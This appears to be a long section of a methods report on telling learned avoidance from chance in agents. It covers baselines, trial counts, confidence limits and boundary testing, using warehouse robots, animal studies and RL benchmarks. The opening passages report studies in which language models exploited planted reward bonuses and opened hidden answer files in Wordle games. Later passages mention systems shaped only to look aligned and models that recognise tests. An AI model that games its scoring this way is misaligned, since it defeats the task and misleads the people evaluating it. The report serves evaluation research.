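An agent's encounters also shape what it learns about behaviour that earns a reward. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. For a developer who wants to prevent it, the unsafe region consists of actions that exploit a flaw in the scoring. A model that has never exploited the flaw may simply not have found it.

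Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such flaws. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with scores from a larger model acting as a judge. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had one irrelevant feature: a particular word or phrase, a blessing, praise of the response itself, or a particular format. For each of the four features, they did one training run on instruction-following tasks and one on health questions.

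The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It never learned to add blessings on the instruction-following tasks or to use the rewarded format on the health questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model rarely produced these features in those settings, so training had little to reinforce. They expect the model would have found both with much longer training, but did not test this.

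The results for blessings support the researchers' explanation. On the health questions, the model began exploiting the blessing bonus after 68 training steps, earlier than in any other run. When asked for blessings, it produced them in 98.67% of 300 trials, so it was clearly able to exploit the bonus. The format is a weaker example because the model managed it in only 66% of trials when asked, so difficulty may have contributed.

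A model can also discover an exploit while in use, without any change to its parameters. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave language models text games to play and access to a folder of files. In one experiment, they hid the answer to the word-guessing game Wordle in the folder. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten games, with a memory of the earlier games in the run. The models often played several games before first opening the answer file. Once a model had opened it, it almost always opened it again in later games. A test of one game per run would have missed many of these exploits.

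Two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never opened the file in this experiment. In a separate test, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the file was to find. Both models opened it in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in none when they had to list the folder's contents themselves. Not opening the file when it was harder to find is therefore poor evidence of restraint. The 100% rate should also be read with some caution, since a model might take being told the location as permission to look.

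GPT-5.4's result in the wider set of games was similarly ambiguous. It exploited planted bugs in 28% of runs but never opened a planted solution. This could be because it was unwilling to read answers or because it didn't look for them.

### Avoidance learned without contact

An agent can learn about a danger without meeting it, though the agents discussed so far have not. People, for example, learn to avoid poison without drinking it, usually because someone has told them about it.

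Another agent in the same experiment did better than the ones that fell into the trap. It was trained with ReQueST, a method that generates imaginary sequences of states, asks the user to label them, and trains a network on the labels. The method looks for sequences that the network predicts to be very good or very bad, for which its predictions are uncertain, or that are unlike any it was trained on. The agent then plans its actions using the trained network.

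ReQueST could query any position on the map, including positions inside the trap. Its network learned to recognise every unsafe state without the agent entering the trap, and when the agent started beside the trap, it went round. The method needs a model of how the environment behaves, and collecting data for that model may involve some visits to unsafe states. Once built, the model can be used for many tasks.

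The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be to show the manager a simulated picture of the robot in a puddle of oil and ask whether this was acceptable.

An agent can also learn avoidance from examples collected by someone else. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, used a simulated sidewalk where going the wrong way ended the episode but brought no penalty. They gave a memory network 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the danger and 38 of an agent moving safely. Instead of being penalized for entering the danger, the learner received a penalty during training whenever its recent steps resembled the dangerous examples closely enough.

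Without the examples, agents survived an average of 115 steps out of a maximum of 150. With them, agents survived 129 steps when a loose resemblance triggered the penalty, 135 with a middle setting, and 108 when only a close match did. But the agents hardly ever reached the goal, and Sanchez and colleagues compare those with the loosest setting to animals that freeze in fear, so some of the extra survival may be due to inactivity. An older method, which learned from single images, reduced survival to 61 steps. It penalised the agent slightly almost all the time, so ending the episode early became the best way to stop losing points.

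Language models can respond to a danger they have only been told about. Roth and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the rules of a game with prompts that also forbade hacks and unintended behaviour. All five models they tested exploited the games less often when the prompt forbade it, but none stopped completely. A model can follow such an instruction from its first game, before it has tried any exploit.

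A language model may also draw on the human writing it learned from, which includes plenty about cheating and why people object to it. In one Wordle run, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the game filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word. In its written reasoning, the model rejected this trick as against the rules, though the game did not penalise it. The model then investigated where the secret word was stored. Written reasoning may not reveal the cause of a model's behaviour, and the prompt had stated that guesses must have five letters. Still, the example shows how a model could decline an exploit it had never been penalised for using.

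Terrace (1963), in *Discrimination learning with and without "errors"*, taught pigeons to peck at a key lit in one colour, which brought food, and not at a key lit in another, which brought none. A peck at the wrong colour counted as an error. Terrace introduced the wrong colour early in training, dimly and briefly at first, then gradually made it brighter and longer-lasting until the two keys differed only in colour.

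Pigeons trained in the usual way made more than 3,000 errors on average over 28 sessions, compared with about 25 for those trained gradually. Terrace concluded that errors are not necessary for learning the difference. In this report's terms, the gradually trained birds had many exposures and very few entries. The comparison with danger is only partial, because the only consequence of an error was wasted effort.

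Such a bird might have learned something about the wrong colour, or only that the right colour brings food. Terrace tested other colours without giving food and found no sign that the wrong colour put the birds off more than the rest. But the birds hardly pecked at any of these colours, so a difference would have been hard to detect. In a later experiment, birds sometimes got food for pecking at any of the colours, so they kept pecking. Most of them pecked least at the colour that had gone unrewarded in training, which suggests that they had learned about that colour specifically.

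The fact that a robot never entered an area during training therefore doesn't prove that it avoids the area by chance. Someone investigating the warehouse robot would also need to know what data, instructions and examples it had received, and might need to compare it with robots trained differently.

### Good dispositions as a by-product of training

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth argues that ordinary training could possibly, but probably won't, produce an aligned AI system without a reliable method for alignment. An aligned system is one that pursues what people actually value.

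Wentworth's argument begins with systems trained to predict data. Neural networks that learn from images often develop a simple internal representation of a tree, although nobody specifies one. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, which keeps the information that helps to predict things elsewhere and leaves out details that make no difference at a distance, such as the position of each molecule. He gives about a 70% chance that prediction would also lead a broad class of systems to develop a simple internal representation of human values.

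Developers would then train the system on feedback about what people want. Feedback reflects human values imperfectly, and a system that learned to predict exactly how people give it could score well by exploiting their mistakes. But if the feedback is noisy, it may be easier for the system to use the representation of human values it already has. The data would have to be good enough to point to that representation, but not detailed enough to show how people produced the feedback. Wentworth is unsure whether any data meets both requirements. He gives this step a 10–20% chance of working if the first succeeds, and the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term.

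An AI system that had come to pursue human values would change its behaviour when the harm to people changed, even if nobody had trained it on that particular harm. People might call it lucky that the system had come to pursue those values, but its avoidance would be learned rather than due to chance, because this response to harm came from its training data.

Luck would also matter at a different time. A robot that avoids oil by chance takes the risk again on every trip, whereas alignment by default depends mainly on whether training happens to produce the right disposition. Copies of the resulting system would all have that disposition or all lack it, and a run of safe episodes would not make a later failure more likely.

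Wentworth accepts that nobody could tell for sure whether alignment by default had worked. He thinks the most likely failure is a system that training has shaped to look as though it does what people want. Such a system could also show no failures in any situation people had thought to check.

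## Setting the chance rate and the number of trials

Whether the robot's 1,000 clean trips are evidence of learning depends on how often a robot indifferent to oil would have driven into the patch. If that robot would have done so on one trip in 50, a clean record would be almost impossible by chance, but at one trip in 5,000 it would have an 82% chance of one. A tester therefore has to estimate this chance rate, p0, before choosing the number of trials.

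The estimate of the chance rate comes from a baseline, an agent or a set of simulated paths meant to behave as the tested agent would if it were indifferent to what it is supposed to avoid. A poor baseline differs from the tested agent in other ways, such as where it goes and how far.

### Random actions and untrained networks

An agent that acts at random is the easiest baseline to run, and it has not learned to avoid anything. But it has not learned the task either, so it goes to different places from a trained agent.

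Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, measured how much difference this makes. They tested agents in SafeLife, a grid world in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent had to create living cells in marked places and then go to an exit. Most boards also contained green living cells that a careful agent would leave alone, but the reward did not depend on them. The researchers scored the damage by comparing the later state of the green cells with the state they would have been in if the agent had never acted. A score of 0 means no disturbance, and an agent that destroys every green cell scores 1.

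Over 13,000 episodes, the random agent scored 0.688 on average. Three DQN agents and three PPO agents, trained for different lengths of time, scored between 0.229 and 0.324. Nothing in their training rewarded these agents for sparing the green cells, so their scores below the random baseline are more likely due to covering less ground than to learned avoidance. The random agent's exploration rate was 0.347, while the trained agents' rates were between 0.069 and 0.205, and PPO agents did more damage in episodes where they explored more.

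Suppose a developer trained PPO with a penalty for harming green cells, and the agent scored 0.24. Although this agent would have done 65% less damage than the random agent, the penalty would have achieved almost nothing, because PPO scored 0.243 after 30 million training steps without it.

In other environments, random actions give a chance rate that is too low, because random movement covers distance slowly. For example, if the oil lies beside the shelves, only a competent robot is likely to reach it.

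Unlike a random agent, an untrained network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If it always takes its top-rated action, it may turn left at every step and circle in the bay, or, with different random starting parameters, go straight into a wall. A tester who averages over many such networks can find out whether training changed the rate of entries, but learning to deliver goods would change that rate even if the robot learned nothing about oil. This baseline is useless for a language-model agent, because an untrained language model produces random symbols that almost never form a valid command, so its chance rate is practically zero.

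### The task-only agent

The best baseline for a competent agent is usually the task-only agent. It has the same skills and the same reasons to travel as the agent under test, so it tends to go to the same places. The trained SafeLife agents were task-only with respect to the green cells, so the score of 0.243 is the right comparison for a PPO agent trained with a penalty.

Even without the penalty, a robot trained only on the task may have a reason to avoid the oil. If the simulated oil makes the wheels spin, a robot that drives through it arrives late and loses reward. The robot will then learn to avoid oil to save time, and its entry rate will be lower than the true chance rate. The same happens if entering the oil ends the episode, because the robot loses the rewards it could have earned afterwards. The tester can avoid this by training the robot where the patch has no effect, then counting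 how often it crosses the patch.

One task-only robot is not enough to set the chance rate, because two training runs that differ only in their random choices can settle on different routes. If one robot goes left of a pillar and another goes right, their chance rates may be 0 and 1. The tester should train several robots and look at the spread of their rates as well as the average.

A language model has usually been trained on text about a danger long before any safety training, so a version with no information about that danger may not exist. In red-team tests, people or programs try to provoke harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends giving these tests a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The tester runs the same test on this model and records how often the harm appears. If the test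 seldom provokes harm even there, a clean result from another model is weak evidence of safety. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate. Even a high rate may overstate how well the test works if the model under test recognises it and behaves differently.

### A safety limit that every agent met

A baseline also shows whether a safety measure can detect failures. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) examined CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, two standard learning algorithms designed to maximise reward while keeping a cost below a limit. The algorithms controlled simulated walking robots. In one test, a robot incurred a cost of 1 for every step it spent outside a safe region, defined by the robot's height and tilt. The limit was 5 per episode.

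On HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane, both algorithms finished with a cost of 0.0. But the safe region contained every state the robot could be in without the episode ending. The limit never constrained the robot, so meeting it showed nothing about what the robot had learned. The robots still fell at least four or five times per training run, and possibly more than 300 times, because a fall could end inside the region.

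Another experiment in the same study gives a baseline for agents with no working safety mechanism. The researchers added a controller that took over whenever the robot left the safe region. When they kept the region at its full size throughout training, the robots never left it in any of ten runs. The controller therefore never took over, and the robots trained just as ordinary PPO agents would. They still fell an average of 3,746 times per run.

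On Ant, a four-legged robot, both algorithms also met the limit on the region, with average costs of 4.2 and 3.5. The robot fell at least 8,000 times per run.

Counting falls directly gives a more useful comparison. On HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO fell 3,899 times per run, compared with 17 for CPO and 9 for PPO-Lagrangian when each fall counted towards their constraint. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. But the two constrained algorithms also earned less reward, so some of the difference may come from slower running. And since a fall ended the episode, ordinary PPO already had some incentive to avoid falling.

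### Simulated paths

Ecologists can't train a turtle on a task alone, so to test whether animals avoid roads, they often simulate an animal that moves in the same way but ignores roads. They then compare how many times the real and simulated animals cross.

In *Road avoidance and its energetic consequences for reptiles*, Paterson, Baxter-Gilbert and colleagues (2019) generated 50 random walks for each of 286 Blanding's turtles and 49 eastern massasauga rattlesnakes fitted with radio transmitters. Each walk started where they first recorded the animal, had the same distribution of step lengths and turning angles as the animal's real path, and spent a roughly similar share of time in suitable habitat.

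The turtles crossed roads 0.85 times per 100 days on average, about 82% of the simulated rate of 1.04. The rattlesnakes crossed 1.3 times, about 42% of the simulated rate of 3.1. Both differences were statistically significant. The median snake never crossed a road, but Paterson and colleagues could not have inferred avoidance from that alone, since a snake indifferent to roads would also cross only about once a month.

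The turtles crossed slow paved roads half as often as expected, but fast paved roads slightly more often (0.23 crossings per 100 days against an expected 0.20). Paterson and colleagues suggest that the habitat beside different roads may have affected the comparison. The simulated random walks do not account for a good nesting site across the road, for example. Paterson and colleagues also leave open whether the avoidance is learned or instinctive, which no comparison with random walks can settle.

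The danger may also have already affected the movements used in the simulation. If an animal speeds up or turns back near roads, the simulated animal will do the same at random places. *Differential Effects of Roads and Traffic on Space Use and Movements*, a study of squirrels in Arizona, reduced this problem by leaving out movements from the quarter of locations closest to roads.

Averages can also hide differences between animals. *Inter-Individual Variability of Stone Marten Behavioral Responses to a Highway* compared each of four martens with its own simulations. One crossed the highway less often than expected, another marginally less often, a third more often, and the fourth about as often as expected. An average over all four might have made martens seem indifferent to highways.

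For the warehouse robot, simulated paths are a poor substitute for a task-only agent because a random walk with the robot's speed and turning patterns would rarely reach the shelves. Simulated paths are more useful for a robot that patrols or searches without a fixed destination.

### Recorded paths and imaginary dangers

A tester can also keep the agent's recorded paths and move the danger instead. The warehouse manager could take the log of 1,000 trips, mark imaginary oil patches of the same size all over the floor plan, and count how many trips cross each one. This method needs no new robot and no model of how the robot moves.

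In *Between Risk and Refuge*, Kessler, Colatskie and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on 14 copperhead snakes in a park near St. Louis. They left the roads in place and moved the paths, which has much the same effect. They rotated each snake's path for the year around its starting point 1,000 times, then made another 1,000 copies with random starting points in the study area and random directions.

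Male snakes crossed roads less often than in at least 99.9% of the random sets under both methods. Females crossed less often than in 98.8% of the rotated sets (P = 0.012), but in only 88.3% of the sets with random starting points (P = 0.117). At the usual 5% threshold, only the comparison with the rotated sets indicates that females avoided roads.

The snakes' preference for roadsides may explain the difference, since both sexes spent far more time within 5 metres of a road than the random paths did. A path moved to a random part of the park has fewer roads nearby to cross, which lowers the chance rate and makes a small number of crossings less surprising. When Kessler and colleagues instead compared each real step with ten others the snake could have taken from the same spot, females were 5.56 times more likely to avoid crossing a road than to cross it, given the choice.

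Averaging over imaginary dangers can also mislead. Suppose the robot always follows the same lane, and the lane passes over 3% of the imaginary patches. The average chance rate is 0.03 per trip, and a formula that treats trips as independent would put the chance of 1,000 clean trips below one in a trillion. But the robot crosses the same 3% of patches on every trip, so a randomly placed patch has a 97% chance of a clean record. The tester should therefore report the share of imaginary patches with clean records, not the average crossing rate.

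The imaginary patches should also be placed where real ones could occur. If forklifts leak oil mainly in the busiest aisle, scattering patches evenly over the floor will make the chance rate too low.

### How many clean trials rule out chance

Suppose that task-only robots cross the patch on one trip in 500, so p0 = 0.002. If trips are independent, an indifferent robot has the following probability of completing n trips without an entry:

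P(clean record) = (1 − p0)^n

For 1,000 trips, this probability is 0.998^1000 = 0.135. An indifferent robot would produce the manager's record more than one time in eight, so the record is inconclusive.

To reject chance at the 5% level, the tester needs n large enough that the probability is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p0)

For p0 = 0.002, this is 2.9957 / 0.002002 = 1,496.4, so the robot needs 1,497 clean trips.

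| Chance rate per trial | Clean trials needed at the 5% level | Clean trials needed at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.002 | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every one. If a manager restarts the count after each accident and waits for 1,497 clean trips in a row, an indifferent robot will complete such a run after about 9,500 trips on average. Choosing the best of several robots causes a similar problem. Among 20 independent and indifferent robots, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level.

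A robot that has learned a lot can also fail if the tester requires a perfect record. A robot that enters the oil at a tenth of the chance rate would have a 74% chance of completing 1,497 clean trips. The tester could instead run about 2,370 trips and allow one entry. An indifferent robot would still have a 5% chance of passing, but the better robot would have about a 92% chance.

Rejecting chance at the 5% level means that a robot behaving like the baseline would rarely have such a clean record. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot has learned to avoid oil. A robot that never left the bay would also pass the test, even if it had not learned to avoid oil.

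### The rule of three

The same formula can give an upper limit on an agent's own entry rate. After n clean trials, the tester looks for the highest rate p at which a clean record would still have a 5% probability:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 medical paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of operations with no complications. They recommend it for samples of more than 30 cases. After 30 trials without an event, the rule gives a limit of 10%, close to the exact figure of 9.5%. After only five, it gives 60%, well above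 the exact figure of 45%.

The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval does not work when no events are observed, because its margin depends on the observed rate, which makes the interval zero plus or minus zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) points out that clinical studies with no adverse events therefore often reported no interval.

For the warehouse robot, 1,000 clean trips give an upper limit of 0.3%. The chance rate of 0.2% is below that limit, so the record does not rule out that the robot enters the oil as often as an indifferent one would.

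The rule can mislead when someone compares two agents. Suppose the robot has no entries in 1,000 trips and a task-only robot has two. The rule gives the first robot a limit of 0.3%, while the simple estimate for the second is 0.2%. Comparing these numbers would make the robot with the better record look worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way. It adds that combining several limits makes the total more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires. If the robot avoided five different hazards on the same 1,000 trips, adding the five limits would give 1.5%. But the robot had no accident of any kind on those trips, so the limit for all five together is still 0.3%.

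### How strongly a clean record favours learning

A test that only tries to reject chance ignores how likely the record would be if the agent had learned. A likelihood ratio takes both into account. Let r be the learned agent's entry rate as a share of the chance rate, so that r = 0 means it never enters and r = 1 means it enters as often as an indifferent agent. For n independent clean trials, the ratio is

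P(clean record if indifferent) / P(clean record if learned) = [(1 − p0) / (1 − r × p0)]^n

A ratio of 1 means that the record is equally likely under both explanations. With p0 = 0.002, r = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the ratio is 0.165, so the record is about six times as likely from a robot that has cut the risk by 90% as from an indifferent one. Even perfect avoidance would raise that factor only to 7.4.

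The odds after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio. If the manager first thought the two explanations equally likely, the probability that the robot is indifferent falls from 50% to 14%. If the manager first thought indifference nine times as likely, because the usual route passes nowhere near the oil, the probability falls from 90% to 60%.

Kaur uses this formula to compare a riskier AI model with one that causes harm half as often (r = 0.5). When harm is rare, the logarithm of the ratio is approximately −n × p0 × (1 − r). For a fixed number of trials, a clean record therefore provides less evidence as the harm gets rarer, since both models would probably pass. The table converts Kaur's results into a measure of how strongly a clean record favours the safer model.

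| Harm rate of the riskier model | Evidence from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for tenfold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.30 times | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times | 460,514 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts. A clean result on it is good evidence against a harm rate of one in 100 prompts, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. Kaur calculates that even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean record provides less than twofold evidence once the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000.

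Kaur's formula also covers the case of a single failure. If the riskier model's harm rate is 1%, it would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure still favours the safer model by a factor of nearly seven. If the rate is 0.1%, one failure favours the riskier model by a factor of about 1.5, while a clean record would favour the safer model by less than that.

These results depend on r, which testers seldom know. An indifferent robot is harder to distinguish from one that halves the risk than from one that eliminates it. With r = 0.5, the manager's 1,000 clean trips favour learning by a factor of only 2.7. The tester should choose the smallest improvement that would matter in practice and calculate the number of trials needed to detect it.

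### Trials that depend on one another

All these formulas assume independent trials. In the most extreme violation of this assumption, a robot with a fixed policy always starts from the same position in a simulator with no randomness. Every trip is then identical, so 1,000 trips provide no more evidence than one.

Partial dependence is more common. The robot might make 25 trips a day on a floor whose layout changes only overnight. If the shelves force it away from the oil on one trip, they will probably do so all day. Statisticians often adjust for such groups with the design effect:

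n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of trials in a group, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 1,000 trips contain about as much information as 294 independent ones. An indifferent robot's chance of a clean record therefore rises from 13.5% to about 56%.

Kaur cautions that putting n_eff into the formula for independent trials gives only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the entry rate vary from group to group. Under this model, with the same average rate and correlation, the indifferent robot has a 37% chance of making 1,000 clean trips. It would take about 3,050 clean trips over 122 days for that chance to fall to 5%.

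Red-team prompts also come in groups, because testers often write many from one template. If an expert adapts each prompt to the model's last answer, Kaur counts the whole session as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Another trial requires a fresh start with a different tester or random seed.

Dependence also matters when an evaluator uses test results to predict outcomes over many attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with several steps that an AI agent must complete in order. An evaluator starts the agent at each step and checks whether it can complete that step. Suppose there are four steps, and the agent fails all ten tries at each. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

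This record is enough to cover 169 attempts at individual steps if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. An agent that keeps its progress needs to succeed once at each step, while one that restarts after each failure needs four successes in a row.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show how a hidden common cause can make a calculation based on averages wrong. Suppose that in 1% of deployments, some unnoticed condition makes every attempt succeed, and in the rest every attempt fails. Tests in separate deployments would give an average success rate of 1% for each step. A calculation that treated the steps as independent would put the chance of completing a two-step task in two attempts at 1 in 10,000, but the real chance is 1 in 100. A smeared camera lens could have the same effect for the warehouse robot, because every spill would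 be invisible until someone cleaned the lens.

### When the chance rate is uncertain

The figure of p0 = 0.002 might come from a task-only robot that entered the oil twice in 1,000 trips. Two entries are too few for a precise estimate. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.024% to 0.72%, so rejecting chance could take anywhere from about 400 to 12,000 clean trips.

When p0 is uncertain, putting its average into the formula understates the probability that an indifferent robot will have a clean record. Suppose p0 is equally likely to be 0.0002 or 0.0038, which average 0.002. An indifferent robot has a 74% chance of completing 1,497 clean trips at the lower rate and a 0.3% chance at the higher rate. These probabilities average 37%, whereas the formula gives 5% for the average rate.

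Comparing the two robots directly avoids the problem. Suppose the task-only robot has two entries in 1,000 trips and the tested robot has none in 1,497. If both robots had the same entry rate, each entry would be about equally likely to fall on any trip. The probability that both entries would fall among the task-only robot's trips would then be 16%, so the comparison does not reject chance. When both robots make the same number of trips, five entries against none are enough to reject chance, because the probability that all five would fall among the task-only robot's trips is 1 in 32, or 3.1%. At a chance rate of 0.002, each robot would need about 2,500 trips for the task-only robot to average five entries.

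If the task-only robot also has a clean record, the tester has only an upper limit on p0. It would be a mistake to use that limit as p0, because the true chance rate might be zero. For example, after 1,000 clean task-only trips, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%. If p0 were set to 0.3%, about 1,000 clean trips from the tested robot would appear to reject chance. An upper limit is cautious when estimating how dangerous a robot is, but when trying to rule out chance, the cautious choice is a low value of p0.

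A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each rate was before the test. When no events have been observed, priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting answers. After 1,000 clean trips, two common choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, give average estimates of about 0.1% and 0.05% respectively. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including everything already known in the prior, and using the full range of plausible rates in later calculations instead of a single cautious limit. In the warehouse, the size of the patch, the width of the aisle and the robot's usual routes would help narrow the range.

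### Missing denominators

These calculations are impossible if researchers report only that no accidents occurred. No entries in 10 trips gives an upper limit of 26% on the entry rate, while no entries in 10,000 trips gives 0.03%.

The denominator must also match the rate being estimated. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an early language model. For four of 328 test prompts, evaluators judged at least one of the model's responses more harmful than a standard refusal. But they had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the documentation does not include the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts would produce at least one harmful response in five attempts, but cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

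Kaur reviewed nine public safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact number of both harmful cases and trials. None of the disclosures described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur recommends that developers report both numbers, say what counts as one trial, and state how many responses they sampled per prompt.

For the warehouse robot, the number of exposures matters as well as the number of trips. If only 40 of the 1,000 trips came within reach of the oil, the record gives an upper limit on the robot's entry rate of about 7% per exposure, compared with 0.3% per trip. The manager might be content with the per-trip limit as long as nothing changes, but the per-exposure limit is more relevant if the robot's new route will take it past the oil every time.

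### Raising the chance rate before adding trials

The tester needs 1,497 clean trips at a chance rate of 0.002 but only six at 0.4, where an indifferent agent has a 4.7% chance of completing six trips without an entry. The tester can often raise the chance rate this much by changing where the trial starts or where the danger lies, which is much quicker than running the robot for months.

The likelihood ratio shows the same advantage. If a robot has cut the risk by 90%, four clean trials at a chance rate of 0.4 provide slightly more evidence of learning than the original 1,000 trips, and six provide nearly three times as much as those trips.

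A higher chance rate helps only if an agent that has learned can still avoid the danger. If oil covers the whole width of the only aisle, a robot that has to make its delivery will drive into it whether it is careful or indifferent. Kaur illustrates this with two hypothetical red-team tests. Both provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models, but the first also provokes it from 10% of safe models and the second from 85%. A single clean trial of the first test is nine times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one, and it provides more evidence of safety than five clean trials of the second.

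The tester also has to measure the chance rate again in the new situation, with task-only robots starting from the same places. The six trials should differ from one another in ways that could affect the outcome, such as the robot's starting position and load.

Six clean trials can show that a robot is unlikely to be indifferent to oil, but the exact upper limit on how often it enters the oil is still 39%. To show that the robot enters oil in its path less than 1% of the time, the tester would need 299 clean trials, all with oil in the robot's path.

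## Placing the agent where the danger is within reach

On an ordinary trip, an indifferent robot has a 0.2% chance of driving into the oil, mainly because its route seldom passes close to the patch. A tester can raise that chance without altering the patch by changing where the robot starts, where it has to go, what rewards it can get, or what pushes it off course. All of these changes can mislead the tester, because they can also make a robot enter or miss the oil for reasons unrelated to anything it has learned about spills.

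### Starting near the boundary

The most direct method is to release the robot a few metres from the oil, with the shelves on the other side of the oil. A robot that has not learned to avoid oil will often drive straight in, so staying out in even a handful of trials is evidence that the robot has learned to avoid it.

The robot must still be able to stay out of the oil. Suppose it is in a narrow aisle and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. At 2 metres per second it needs 2 metres to stop, so if the tester releases it 1.5 metres from the oil at that speed, it will enter the oil whatever its policy. At 1 metre per second it needs only half a metre, so releasing it from the same spot is a fair test.

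Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a start with no escape gives no information about the policy. They run several trained policies from each candidate start and keep the start only if at least one escapes. Among these, they prefer starts where most policies fail. The check is conservative and may discard some of the hardest fair tests, because a better policy might have escaped where all of these failed.

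An unfamiliar starting point can also disorient a robot. If it has always set off from the bay, it may never have seen the aisle from this angle, and may drive into the oil because it can't tell where it is. To check for this, the tester can release it from the same spot when the aisle is dry. If it still can't reach the shelves, the starting point is a poor test of avoidance.

### Rerouting and lures

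The tester can instead move the start and the goal so that the shortest route crosses the oil but a longer way round remains. The robot then encounters the oil in the middle of its task, at its normal speed, after seeing it from a distance. This shows whether the robot still avoids the oil when doing so takes longer. In the trap experiment in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, moving the start to the far corner was enough to reveal that the agents had not learned about the trap.

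A new shortest route exposes the robot to the oil only if the robot takes that route. A robot that has memorised the way along the north wall may keep to it even when it is slower, and produce another clean record without coming near the oil. The tester therefore has to log how close each trip came to the oil.

A lure is an extra reward placed beyond the danger or inside it. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step and 100 for entering oil, and a shortcut through the oil saves 20 steps. A robot that had learned the penalty would refuse the shortcut, because it would lose 100 points to save 20. But if the tester adds a 150-point bonus that can be reached only through the oil, crossing earns the robot a net 50 points. Even a robot that knew the penalty exactly would then drive in, so its entry would show that the designers had set the penalty too low for that situation, not that the robot had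 failed to learn it.

A series of increasingly large lures is more informative than a single lure. An indifferent robot takes the shortcut as soon as it saves anything, while a robot that has learned the penalty should avoid the shortcut until the gain approaches 100.

### Pushing the agent towards the danger

A tester can also take over the controls for a few steps, steer the robot towards the oil, and then hand control back to test whether the robot can recover. A robot that has learned to keep its distance may never have practised getting away from the edge, and may respond badly if a colleague bumps it there.

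The tester is responsible for any entry that happens while the tester is steering, so an entry counts against the robot only if it comes after the robot has regained control with room to stop. A hard push can also put the robot in positions it would never reach in use, such as sideways across the aisle at full speed.

### Finding boundary states by search

The edge of the danger is harder to find in a simulator with millions of states than on a warehouse floor, where anyone can see the oil. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) presents a way to find it automatically, which was tried on agents that play the video game Super Mario Bros.

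A state is called bad if every policy that starts there ends in an unsafe state. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action from it can lead to a bad state. For example, Mario is in a boundary state when he stands at the edge of a pit and in a bad state once he is falling into it.

The method works as follows:

1. A search program starts at the beginning of the level, tries an action, then tries another from the state it reaches, and so on. Because results can be random, it repeats each action. It needs 22 repeats to have a 90% chance of seeing a result that occurs 10% of the time.
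2. When the program reaches an unsafe state, it backtracks and tries a different action. If every action from a state has failed, it marks that state as a dead end and backtracks further.
3. When the program reaches the goal, it stops. It records the successful path and picks out the states on that path from which it had also gone down a dead end. These are the boundary states.
4. To test an agent, the program replays the path up to a boundary state and hands over control. The agent fails if it reaches an unsafe state within the next 40 steps.

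The search program reached the goal from each of these boundary states, so an agent started in one of them has a way to escape. Tappler and colleagues also started agents slightly before and after each boundary state, which exposed failures that did not appear when agents started exactly at the boundary. In another set of tests, they backed up a few steps and tried every combination of actions from there, to push the agent off course systematically.

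The agent with the most available actions failed about 38% of the basic tests, while the safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10%. The first agent had the least trouble at the early boundary states, which it had explored most in training.

These figures don't show how much of the safety was learned. An agent with only two actions has fewer ways to go wrong, so even a random player might survive more often. A tester would need to know how often a player indifferent to danger dies when it has the same actions and starting points.

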